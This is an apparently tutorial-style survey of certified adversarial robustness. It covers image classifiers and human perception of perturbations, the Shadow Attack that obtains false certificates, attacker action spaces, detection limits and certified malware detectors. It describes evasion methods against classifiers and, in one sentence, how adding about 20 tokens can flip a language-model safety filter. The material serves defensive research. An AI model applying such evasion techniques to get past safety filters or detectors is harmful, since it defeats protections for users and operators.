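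Tramèr and colleagues prove, in a simple model with two classes, that a classifier can keep its answer past the point where the true label changes. The true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which equals +½ or −½. A second feature, x₂, equals +1 or −1. It has little to do with the label in the world but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up data. A classifier that uses only x₂ keeps its answer for every change of up to 0.99 per feature, so its measured robust accuracy is almost perfect. Yet an attacker can reverse the true label by changing x₁ by just over ½, and under such an attack the classifier is always wrong.

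Broader training data helped somewhat, as we would expect if the fault lies in the data. Networks trained on rotated and shifted digits as well as attacked ones agreed with people more often, but at large radii they still agreed less often than the undefended network.

### No radius prevents both failures

A smaller radius would have avoided the failure at 0.4, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no radius solves the problem entirely. They call a distance aligned with human judgment if every input is nearer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. Pixel distances are not aligned, because a small rotation that people barely notice can move an image farther than repainting the object in it.

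Let ε*(x) be the length of the smallest change that gives x another true label, and let x₂ be the image at the end of that change. Where alignment fails, there is also some x₁ that has the same label as x but lies farther away than x₂. An operator can choose between two kinds of radius:

- With a radius below ε*(x), the certificate covers neither x₁ nor x₂, and the classifier may get x₁ wrong although people see no difference in content.
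- With a radius of ε*(x) or more, the ball contains x₂, and the classifier must give x₂ the wrong label.

A large radius is worse than a small one because it guarantees an error, while a small radius only leaves open whether the classifier is right about x₁, and it may well be. For a security claim, this favours a radius that is too small, with other evidence for inputs outside the ball.

The paper's lemma is that building a fully aligned distance to replace pixel distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, we could keep one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. By the definition of alignment, the example of the right class is always nearest, so this classifier makes no mistakes. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can get an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier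 puts them in the same class and 1 if it does not.

The lemma applies only to full alignment, which would require any two photographs of goldfinches, however different, to be closer to each other than either is to any photograph of a pineapple. A certificate requires only that the true label stays the same within the radius. An imperfect distance can meet that requirement if the radius is small enough, though someone still has to find out how small.

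### Measuring the gap between classes

One approach uses the distance to the nearest image of another class. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, balls of radius greater than D/2 around them overlap, so no classifier can label both images correctly and stay constant on each ball. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) used a cruder rule with a wide safety margin. It took the average l2 distance from a training image to one of the opposite class and assumed that changes one tenth that size preserve the label.

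In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest l-infinity gap between training images of different classes. It was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. They proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate on such data and constant around each image out to half the gap, and concluded that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

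Half the gap is 0.37 for MNIST, so the radius of 0.4 was too large even by this rule. A radius of 0.3 passes, yet people relabelled a fifth to a quarter of the digits at that radius. The rule fails because it uses only the images in MNIST. People can read many other digits, and one from another class may be much closer than any in the dataset. Half the gap is therefore an upper limit on a defensible radius, and smaller radii may still be unsafe.

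Class separation is also a poor guide for choosing the training radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training at less than a fifth of the radius that class separation suggested.

### Measuring human perception

Most papers justify their radius by saying that people cannot see the changes, as Zargarbashi and colleagues still do in 2026. A change nobody can see cannot alter the label people give, so an imperceptible radius is safe. A radius can also be safe without being imperceptible, since people can notice a change and still read the same digit.

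Studies of perception therefore measure two limits, the point where people notice a change and the point where they no longer recognise the class. In a user study in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers picked out the altered face photograph 60.8 percent of the time at 8/255 per pixel and 88.3 percent at 16/255. This suggests that changes become visible near 8/255 in these photographs, but does not show when a face would look like somebody else's. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) set both limits by eye on CIFAR-10, at 16/255 for visibility and 30/255 for recognition.

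The second of those figures is much too high. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined CIFAR-10 images altered by at most 8/255, the standard radius for benchmarks and less than a sixth of the gap between classes. The best network in the study got 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images wrong. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify those 2,629. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images failed that test, about 7 percent of the whole test set. The researchers estimate that people would score about 90 percent on the full attacked set.

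In 39 percent of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same new label. The benchmark counted these answers as errors. If a horse had come to look like something else, a network with a certificate at 8/255 for the original image would still have had to call it a horse. When the team removed the invalid images, the network's score rose from 73.7 to 79.5 percent. Three labellers from the research team are too few to establish a rate, but others have seen the same effect. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes successful attacks within 8/255 that also changed what people saw, and therefore questions the benchmark's assumption.

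The same radius can be nearly invisible in one study and change the label in another, partly because images differ in size, and a CIFAR-10 image has few pixels to define an object. How the changes are chosen matters more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and asked people to sort them into nine categories of animal. Random changes with an l2 length of up to 30 left people's answers stable, and so did changes designed to fool an ordinary network. When the changes were designed against an adversarially trained network, about 90 percent of people's answers at length 30 no longer matched the original category. The researchers could also steer people toward a chosen category 60 percent of the time, against 11 percent by chance.

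Testing people with noise or with attacks on weak networks therefore makes them look more robust than they are. A study meant to justify a certified radius has to search for the changes that affect people most, because the certificate covers those changes too.

### Robust networks and human categories

Two studies from 2026 suggest that, despite these results, robust networks do not see as people do, so their labels may not change where people's labels do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand changes of 4/255, using an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched individual people's answers 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, whereas the majority answer of other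 people matched them 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

The average had to be about 50 percent, because when two classifiers disagree and a person must choose one of their answers, exactly one classifier agrees with the person. None of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others. A better test comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. The study shows that training for robustness leaves a large gap between a classifier's categories and ours. It doesn't show that labels change within 4/255, because the pictures came from a generator and were not small alterations of photographs.

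Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured that gap geometrically. They estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently puts in one class, meaning the number of independent directions in which those images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, but even the most robust network had a dimension far above that of natural images.

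### Radii that differ by class or by image

Since ε*(x) differs from image to image, a single radius for a whole collection will be too large for some images and smaller than necessary for others. A digit classifier could use a smaller radius for 4s and 9s, which a short stroke can confuse, than for 0s and 1s. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each test image to another class, which would at least set an upper limit on that image's radius.

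The problem is harder in text, where a few words can reverse the meaning. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that adding 20 tokens (words or parts of words) is enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A filter whose output stayed the same after every such addition would misclassify some of the resulting requests.

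Variable radii complicate the check at run time because the service cannot identify the original the attacker started from, or its radius. To be safe, it has to certify the largest radius that any possible original nearby would allow. A smaller radius for 4s also does not make attackers alter 4s any less. Perception can show which certificates are worth having, but assuming a limit on the attacker requires a separate argument, such as the effort needed to make larger changes.

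Cullen and colleagues make a related complaint about how researchers report radii. A radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know whether all the other images in the collection lie within that distance of the input or none do.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

Perception studies often use l-infinity limits, while randomized smoothing gives l2 radii, so comparing them requires a conversion. An l2 radius of r guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√d for an image with d values. For an l2 radius of 0.5, the figures are:

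| Images | Values d | √d | Guaranteed change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 0.33/255 |

Image files usually store whole grey levels, so the smallest change to a value is one level. On ImageNet, this certificate covers a one-level change to at most 16,256 values, about 11 percent of the values in an image.

In the other direction, an l-infinity certificate of ε guarantees an l2 radius of only ε, because an attacker could put the entire l2 change into one value. The l-infinity ball also includes changing all d values by ε, which has an l2 length of ε√d. An l2 certificate would therefore need a radius of 1.74 to cover the standard benchmark attack on CIFAR-10, where ε is 8/255, and 11.2 to cover the MNIST classifier's ε of 0.4.

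A smoothed network with an l2 radius of 0.5 may still withstand changes of 8/255 to every value, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

### Photographs at the radii in use

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task with strongly robust models, and they expected other tasks to show the same trade-off once such models existed. The invalid images at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 have since confirmed that expectation. They also count against the objection that MNIST is too simple a task and that radii on real photographs are too small for labels to change.

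On ImageNet the objection is mostly right for now. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple by a change of l2 length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry by a change of length 22. The largest radius at which Hedayatnia and colleagues reported certified accuracy is 3, less than a sixth of the smaller change. Both changes are small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130 according to Gaziv and colleagues.

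A small radius leaves out some changes that a classifier should ignore. Tramèr and colleagues also added random noise of length 19 to the goldfinch image, and they describe the result as imperceptible. A certificate wide enough to cover that noise would also cover the pineapple. Keeping the radius at 3 avoids this but gives no guarantee about the noise.

Changes shorter than 19 or 22 can also matter, because an attacker needs less to alter a small object. If an object fills 10 by 10 pixels and differs from its background by 0.3 in each colour value, painting it out takes a change of length 0.3 × √300, or 5.2. With a contrast of 0.15, the length is 2.6, which is within a radius of 3. An operator whose filter has to find small or faint objects should have people label altered versions of photographs containing them before relying on a certificate of that size.

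## Wrong answers with valid certificates: inputs far from any natural image

The certified digit classifier failed inside its certified radius, on images whose true label had changed. An attacker can also keep the true label and make a change larger than the radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced a method for this called the Shadow Attack. It alters photographs so that people still recognise the object, but the classifier chooses a wrong class and the certification method issues a certificate for it. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

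### The Shadow Attack

Most attacks keep the change short, so the altered image usually ends up just across the boundary of the wrong class. Noisy copies of it then fall on both sides of the boundary, and randomized smoothing gives it a small radius or none. The Shadow Attack pushes the image deep into the wrong class. It sets no limit on the length of the change δ and searches for the δ that maximises

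−L(x + δ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ)

L is the classifier's loss for the wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image. It is low only if the classifier assigns nearly all the copies to the wrong class, and a near-unanimous vote produces a large radius. The other terms, weighted by the λs, keep the change inconspicuous. C is large if the change shifts the overall level of a colour, TV (total variation) is large if neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, and D is large if the red, green and blue values of a pixel change by different amounts. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can have a large l2 norm and still be hard to notice.

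The program repeats the search for every wrong class and keeps the best result. On ImageNet it tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, to save computing time. The attack succeeded on every test image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A version that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded on 98.5 percent of them.

| Images | Noise level σ | Mean certified radius, natural images | Mean certified radius, attack images |
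|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attack images have larger radii on average than natural images, but their figures show this only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the radii are about equal at σ = 0.25, and the natural images have much larger radii at the higher noise levels. The small number of target classes may explain part of this.

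If the radii are roughly normally distributed, with the standard deviations in the paper, requiring a larger radius would reject many natural images and still let some attack images through. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a minimum radius of 0.5 would let through about 86 percent of the attack images and only 45 percent of the natural ones. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, a minimum of 1.0 would stop about 87 percent of the attack images, but also nearly half of the natural ones. An attacker who can try several photographs could still get one through.

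The attack also works on networks with interval bounds. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a refinement of interval bound propagation. For the eight larger networks trained at a radius of 8/255, an average of 28.8 percent of natural images got the right class and a certificate. After the attack, 32.7 percent of images got a wrong class and a certificate. At 2/255 the figures were 46.1 and 50.2 percent. (The paper's text gives about 15 percent for attack images at 2/255, which does not match its own table.)

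### Why the certificates are still true

Suppose the smoothed classifier gives the original photograph x the right class with radius R₁, and the attack image x′ a wrong class with radius R₂. Its answer is "swan" everywhere in the ball around x and "hook" everywhere in the ball around x′. The balls therefore cannot overlap, and

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ R₁ + R₂

With the CIFAR-10 averages at σ = 0.5, the attacker has to move the image by at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12, more than either radius. This change can still be inconspicuous, because spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it is about five grey levels out of 255 per value.

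Mangal and colleagues' theorem about the run-time check does not apply to a change this long. The certificate for x′ correctly rules out that someone made x′ by changing an image from another predicted class by less than R₂, but the actual change was longer.

### What a certificate reveals about an input

A certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class. Cullen and colleagues object to the common description of it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because if the received input is itself adversarial, the nearest input in a different class may have the correct class. Their theorem therefore states that a certificate cannot establish whether anyone has attacked the input.

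Their constant classifier is the extreme case. It gives one class 75 percent of the votes on every input, so with σ = 0.5 it certifies even pictures of random noise at a radius of 0.34.

The theorem leaves open whether a radius could be useful evidence of an attack without proving one. Cullen and colleagues consider using the radius to rank inputs by risk, since adversarial examples tend to lie near class boundaries and so may have smaller radii, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical support. The CIFAR-10 results are a good reason to distrust it, since the attack images there had the larger radii. How well a radius indicates an attack depends on the attacker's method, which the attacker can change.

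From this they argue that today's certified guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". An operator who hears that a model has guaranteed robustness may see no need for other protection, and a manager without technical training may not know how narrow the guarantee is. They compare this to differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals, where a formal guarantee can become advertising.

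Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security without making it complete, but they expect the false sense of safety to be harmful. They cite no operator who dropped other defences because of a certificate, so this harm is a plausible prediction.

How much partial protection helps depends on what else the attacker can do. The marketplace filter with a certificate at 0.5 would stop someone who downloads a standard attack program and leaves its limit at 0.5. But a Shadow Attack needs the same access to the model as an ordinary attack that uses the model's weights, and a similar kind of computation. The certificate therefore makes it only slightly harder for someone who knows about the attack to get a photograph past the filter.

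### What real attackers can submit

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained that research on defences had mostly studied games unconnected with any real security problem. They sorted attackers by action space, the set of inputs an attacker can submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
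| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirates crop or re-film a pay-per-view boxing match to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A television advertisement contains a hidden command for a voice assistant |
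| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content | Spammers design an image that contains their advertisement and evades the filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Malware belongs in the same group as spam, since it can take any form as long as it still works. The voice assistant is the least certain example, because the attacker could play any sound unless someone in the room might become suspicious and the device does not reply aloud to the command.

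A norm-ball certificate covers none of these action spaces in full. It comes closest to covering indistinguishable change, because a small enough change in any norm is invisible. However, some changes that people barely notice, such as shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, are usually large in every lp norm. A radius wide enough to cover them could also include changes of content, like the one from goldfinch to pineapple. Copyright pirates make changes far outside any practical ball. Spammers who draw an image from scratch have no original, so there is no ball to certify.

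Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that attackers would want to fool and could fool only with an indistinguishable change. They found none that convinced them. Attackers often benefit from being subtle, but if a subtle change fails, they can usually make a more visible one or start from a different input.

Researchers most often cited the example of a stop sign altered almost invisibly to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over is easier and works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down.

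### The bird-or-bicycle contest

A test of defences should not confine attackers to a ball if real attackers are not confined to one. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest on this principle, with the deliberately easy task of deciding whether a photograph contains a bird or a bicycle.

Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" and publish its code and weights. Attackers could then submit any image of a bird or a bicycle, but not one showing both. They could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, combine pictures in an image editor or use a generative model. At least three people would check each image, and it would count only if all of them were sure of the label. The object also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and it had to fill at least half the picture.

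An attacker would win with one image that all the judges called a bird and the classifier called a bicycle, or the other way round. The first defence to last 90 days would win half of the prize money.

Abstention makes this goal more plausible because the defender does not need to name the object in every strange picture, only to avoid answering when the classifier might be wrong. To exclude a classifier that always abstains, the rules required correct answers on 80 percent of a private set of clean photographs. The classifier could abstain on the other 20 percent and on any image from an attacker. A defence could therefore qualify by answering only on photographs very similar to the clean set. It might be safe, but it would not be very useful. The organisers reserved the right to run further tests for overfitting.

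A classifier loses if it makes one error, because an average error rate means little when the attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who finds one image that works can submit it repeatedly. Brown and colleagues wanted classifiers that never make a confident mistake on an unambiguous image, and a single counterexample shows that a classifier doesn't meet that standard.

The contest was to begin with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Two changed individual pixels and the other rotated and shifted the image. Brown and colleagues did not think beating these attacks would prove much. To show why, they added random noise to each input and rounded the classifier's scores to 0 or 1. This completely stopped both pixel attacks by hiding the information they depended on, but it did not solve the underlying problem.

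*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, September 2018) announced the warm-up and released the dataset. The full contest was to start once researchers had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks. At the time of the announcement, the rules were still a draft and the prize amount was undecided. It is unclear whether the full contest ever began.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a network trained to resist attacks on images from the dataset. When the researchers attacked this network, the altered images of bicycles had obvious features of birds. The judges might have rejected such images as ambiguous under the contest rules.

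### The ImageNet competition

One competition that did finish had only attackers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,007 submissions from around one hundred teams. (The winners' paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), gives 1,559 teams, perhaps because it counts everyone who registered.) Teams had no access to the target networks and altered photographs that those networks classified correctly.

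In the final stage, the organisers ran each team's program on 5,000 photographs the teams had not seen. For each successful attack, five people judged whether the content had changed and rated the picture's quality. The winning program had fooled the target networks on 83 percent of photographs in the previous stage, and its pictures in the final averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality.

Although the competition was unrestricted, the winners used ordinary l-infinity changes. Their program tried limits from 4/255 to 64/255 and stopped at the smallest one that fooled a set of stand-in networks. The competition is better evidence about attacks than about defences, because the target networks could not abstain and had no protection beyond padding and blurring the image.

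### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A service could add an out-of-distribution detector, a filter that rejects inputs unlike the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the basic rule, which is to compute a score s(x) for how unfamiliar the input is and reject the input if the score is at least a threshold λ. This is a sensible protection against random noise and pictures of things the classifier never learned. The constant classifier's certificates for such inputs would do less harm if the filter rejected those inputs first.

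A filter is less suited to stopping the Shadow Attack, because the altered swan still looks like an ordinary photograph, and real photographs contain shadows too. A filter sensitive enough to reject it would probably also reject many genuine photographs.

An attacker can also study the filter. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this matters when attackers move second, because they can design inputs to get past the filter, and the defender has no fixed distribution to learn from. If attackers instead use a fixed method that does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect their inputs and train a detector on them. Many early detectors of adversarial examples failed because attackers could design inputs to get past them.

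*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trained the classifier and the detector together to withstand attacks on both. Its AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one, was 3.15 points above the next best method's on clean inputs and 7.07 points above it under attack. The gain under attack is an average over the attacks the researchers tried, so, like the failed attacks that certificates were meant to replace, it doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

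Adding a certificate to the detector helps only if the certificate covers missed attacks. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector that keeps learning while in use. Its certificates limit the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake and the contamination of the data it learns from. To test them, the researchers moved each unfamiliar input toward the nearest normal one:

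x′ = (1 − ε)x + εr

With no attack, the detector caught 61.5 percent of the unfamiliar inputs. It caught 21.6 percent at attack strength ε = 0.25, 4.1 percent at 0.5 and 0.4 percent at 0.75. The certificates held throughout and false alarms became slightly rarer, even though the detector was useless against this attack.

The test favours the attacker because the researchers moved points in the network's internal feature space, whereas a real attacker would need to find an input that produces those features. At high strengths, the moved points are also so close to normal data that some may be harmless.

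### Certified detection

Another approach certifies that the system will reject every successful attack within a given budget. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this using the margin, the gap between the top two class scores. Suppose the classifier is right about the original input, and an attacker changes the predicted class by moving the input at most ε in l2 distance. The input must cross a class boundary, where the margin is zero, so the margin can grow only over the part of ε that remains. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the margin is then at most √2·L·ε, so a detector that rejects every input with a margin up to that value catches every such attack.

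With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the detector rejects inputs with margins up to 0.71. These are the inputs with a certified radius of 0.5 or less, so the detector is the same as the run-time check for Lipschitz networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the guarantee covers 100 percent of successful attacks within the budget.

The new part is the extension to ordinary networks, whose proven value of L is too large to be useful. The detector perturbs the input it receives, measures how quickly the margin changes nearby, and uses this rate as a local estimate of L. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails for that input. On VGG16, a standard image network, the detectors rejected every within-budget attack on CIFAR-10 images, but the researchers could formally certify only 62 to 82 percent of those rejections.

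The method's drawback is false alarms. With a budget of 0.5, one of the detectors rejected 93.6 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images on VGG16. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2 percent, and the detector still caught at least 99 percent of attacks. The best results are at small budgets. A budget of ε = 0.1 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by about 25 levels. At that budget, on a large ImageNet transformer, the method caught every attack and rejected 3.6 percent of clean photographs. The strongest earlier detector without a guarantee caught 89.5 percent of attacks and rejected 11.2 percent of clean photographs.

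Zhang and colleagues state that they make no claim about attackers who exceed the budget. One of their motivating cases is an uploader who alters a forbidden picture just enough to get it past a content filter. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, that attacker can make any content-preserving change and is not limited to the announced budget. A Shadow Attack image lies far from the boundary by design, so its margin is large and would not trigger a rejection by the detector.

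*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also gives a theoretical reason not to expect too much from detection, by showing how to turn a detector into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts all clean inputs and rejects every successful attack within a distance r. Given an image that someone has altered by up to r/2, the robust classifier searches all images within r/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class predicted for that image. The search always succeeds because the original is among those images and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within r of the original and has passed the detector, so its predicted class is correct.

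The search would take far too long in practice, which is why the title includes "nearly". Still, a claim to detect all attacks at a large distance implies that a robust classifier exists at half that distance. There is reason to doubt the claim if the best known classifiers fall far short of that.

### Controlling how inputs arrive

An operator can also restrict how inputs reach the classifier. If every picture comes from the operator's own camera, an attacker cannot choose the pixel values directly. A Shadow Attack image would have to work after someone printed it and held it up to the lens, and its fine adjustments might be lost in the process.

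The attacker can still change what is in front of the camera. The boxing pirates re-film a television screen, and a camera that cryptographically signed its pictures would sign those too. Disguises and knocked-over stop signs also produce genuine, unaltered pictures.

A service that controls the channel could enforce a norm limit of 0.5, rather than assume it, only by comparing each input with the original. If it had the original, it could simply classify that. The limit makes more sense for interference of known maximum strength, such as a weak signal that an attacker induces in a sensor's cable. An engineer could measure the strongest possible signal, convert it to an l2 length and compare it with the certified radius. A security claim based on this comparison would be sound for the cable, but the scene in front of the camera would need a separate argument.

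## Malware and phishing detectors: measuring the attacker's cost instead of pixel distance

An operator can sometimes control how pictures reach a classifier, but anyone can write a program or put up a web page. Malware authors, and phishers who build fake login pages to steal passwords, start from content of their own, like the spammers in Gilmer and colleagues' classification of attackers. Their only constraint is that the program must still work and the page must still deceive people, so we expect them to make the easiest change that gets past the detector.

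Such changes have worked on real products. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how one team evaded the phishing-page classifier in Google's Chrome browser by adding features typical of harmless pages. Another team inserted content into malicious PDF files and lowered their scores on a detector called PDFrate from nearly 100 percent to a median of about 33 percent. The harmless content outweighed the evidence of malice, which was still present.

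### Why a norm ball says little here

Many malware detectors examine a file without running it and reduce it to a list of features, such as the library functions it imports. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. As Rashid and Such (2023) point out in *MalProtect*, an attacker cannot change a call to CreateFile() by 0.05. The l2 distance between two programs is the square root of the number of features that differ, so a ball of radius 0.5 around a program contains no program with different features, and a ball of radius 3 allows up to nine changes.

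The bigger problem is that the distance counts every change equally. A malware author can import hundreds of unused libraries with almost no effort, but removing the code that encrypts a victim's files would defeat the purpose of ransomware. A radius of 3 is therefore far too small for additions and larger than necessary for removals that break the malware.

Norms work no better for detectors that read raw bytes. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte, so the value at nearly every position changes. The two files also have different lengths, and an lp norm can only compare inputs of the same length.

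### Deleting bytes at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead uses edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. It is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes bytes instead of adding noise. The method makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability p. A network trained on such fragments then classifies each copy as malicious or benign, and each classification counts as a vote. The method uses 1,000 copies to choose the class and another 4,000 to find a lower bound m on that class's vote share.

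Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability p^r, a copy loses all r of them, and what remains is exactly what the same deletions would have left of the original. The attacker can therefore change at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes. Insertions and deletions do no more damage than replacements, so the certified radius is the largest whole number r for which

p^r ≥ 3/2 − m

With p = 0.995, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 138 bytes. The results below are for a public collection of Windows programs.

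| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Largest possible radius | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | no certificate | no certificate |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 bytes | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 bytes | 688 bytes |

At 99.5 percent deletion, certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91 percent. The failure probability was 5 percent per file, fifty times the usual figure for images. Surprisingly, the detector can work with one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that simple signals such as file size or byte frequencies may be enough on this collection. The method did worse on files from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with dozens of antivirus products. On these files, deleting 99 percent of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9 to 86.9 percent.

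Attackers have little reason to make harmless files look malicious, so the detector can give up robustness in that direction. If 5 percent of the votes are enough to call a file malicious, the median radius rises to 578 bytes for malicious files and falls to 10 for harmless ones, while the error rates stay almost the same.

### How many bytes real changes involve

The researchers also ran five published attacks. The table gives each attack's size and its success rate against an ordinary detector and a smoothed one. The smoothed detector in this test deleted 97 percent of bytes, so its certificates covered changes of at most 22 bytes.

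| Attack | Median edit distance | Success, ordinary detector | Success, smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| Edits an obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Moves code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Fills unused space with noise | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Appends parts of harmless programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

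A radius of 128 bytes covers the typical header attack, but those attacks rarely worked. The attacks that did work typically changed at least 17.2 KB, which is 25 times the largest median radius of 688 bytes. Certifying a radius of 17.2 KB would require deleting about 99.996 percent of the bytes, leaving around ten bytes of a 250,000-byte program.

Small radii may be more useful against edits aimed at simpler tools. Huang and colleagues ran a set of YARA rules, which security companies use to search files for known patterns, and found that in 83 percent of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could probably evade most of those rules with an edit of that size.

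One argument for edit distance as a reasonable proxy for the attacker's effort is that an attack that works through a file in small steps makes more edits the longer it runs. This holds for some attacks, but an attacker can also easily copy 2 MB from a harmless program. Every attack in the test had the same limit of 200 rounds, whether it changed 17 bytes or two million.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) tests a later method, which deletes a larger share of long inputs than of short ones, on text but not on programs. A varying deletion rate is harder to certify because an attacker who changes an input's length also changes the rate. On spam emails averaging 228 words, the mean certified radius was 5.03 words at a fixed deletion rate of 90 percent, 6.25 words when the rate rose with length, and 12.35 words when the rate was also tuned for each range of lengths. Accuracy stayed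 near 97 percent. These are good gains, but a spammer can easily rewrite more than twelve words.

### Making additions useless

Since adding content is so cheap, a detector could simply give no credit for it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained a classifier f whose malice score can never fall when a feature goes from absent to present:

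if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Suppose an ordinary detector adds 3 points for code that encrypts files, subtracts 1 for each common harmless library, and raises an alarm at a total of 2 or more. Ransomware that imports two such libraries scores 1 and goes undetected. A monotonic detector has no negative weights, so the score stays at 3 or more however many libraries the attacker adds. The certificate needs no radius because it covers any number of additions, even by an attacker who knows every weight.

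The guarantee depends on features being hard for an attacker to remove. Incer and colleagues kept eight of the 13 feature categories they examined. They kept imported functions, file operations and Windows registry changes because a malware author would probably have to rewrite part of the program to remove them. They dropped features that an attacker can change at will, such as IP addresses and header data.

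On over a million programs, the classifier detected 62 percent of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. This was about 13 percent less than what an ordinary classifier detected using all the features, a loss the researchers call the "cost of security". The guarantee does not cover the 38 percent of malware that evaded detection without being altered.

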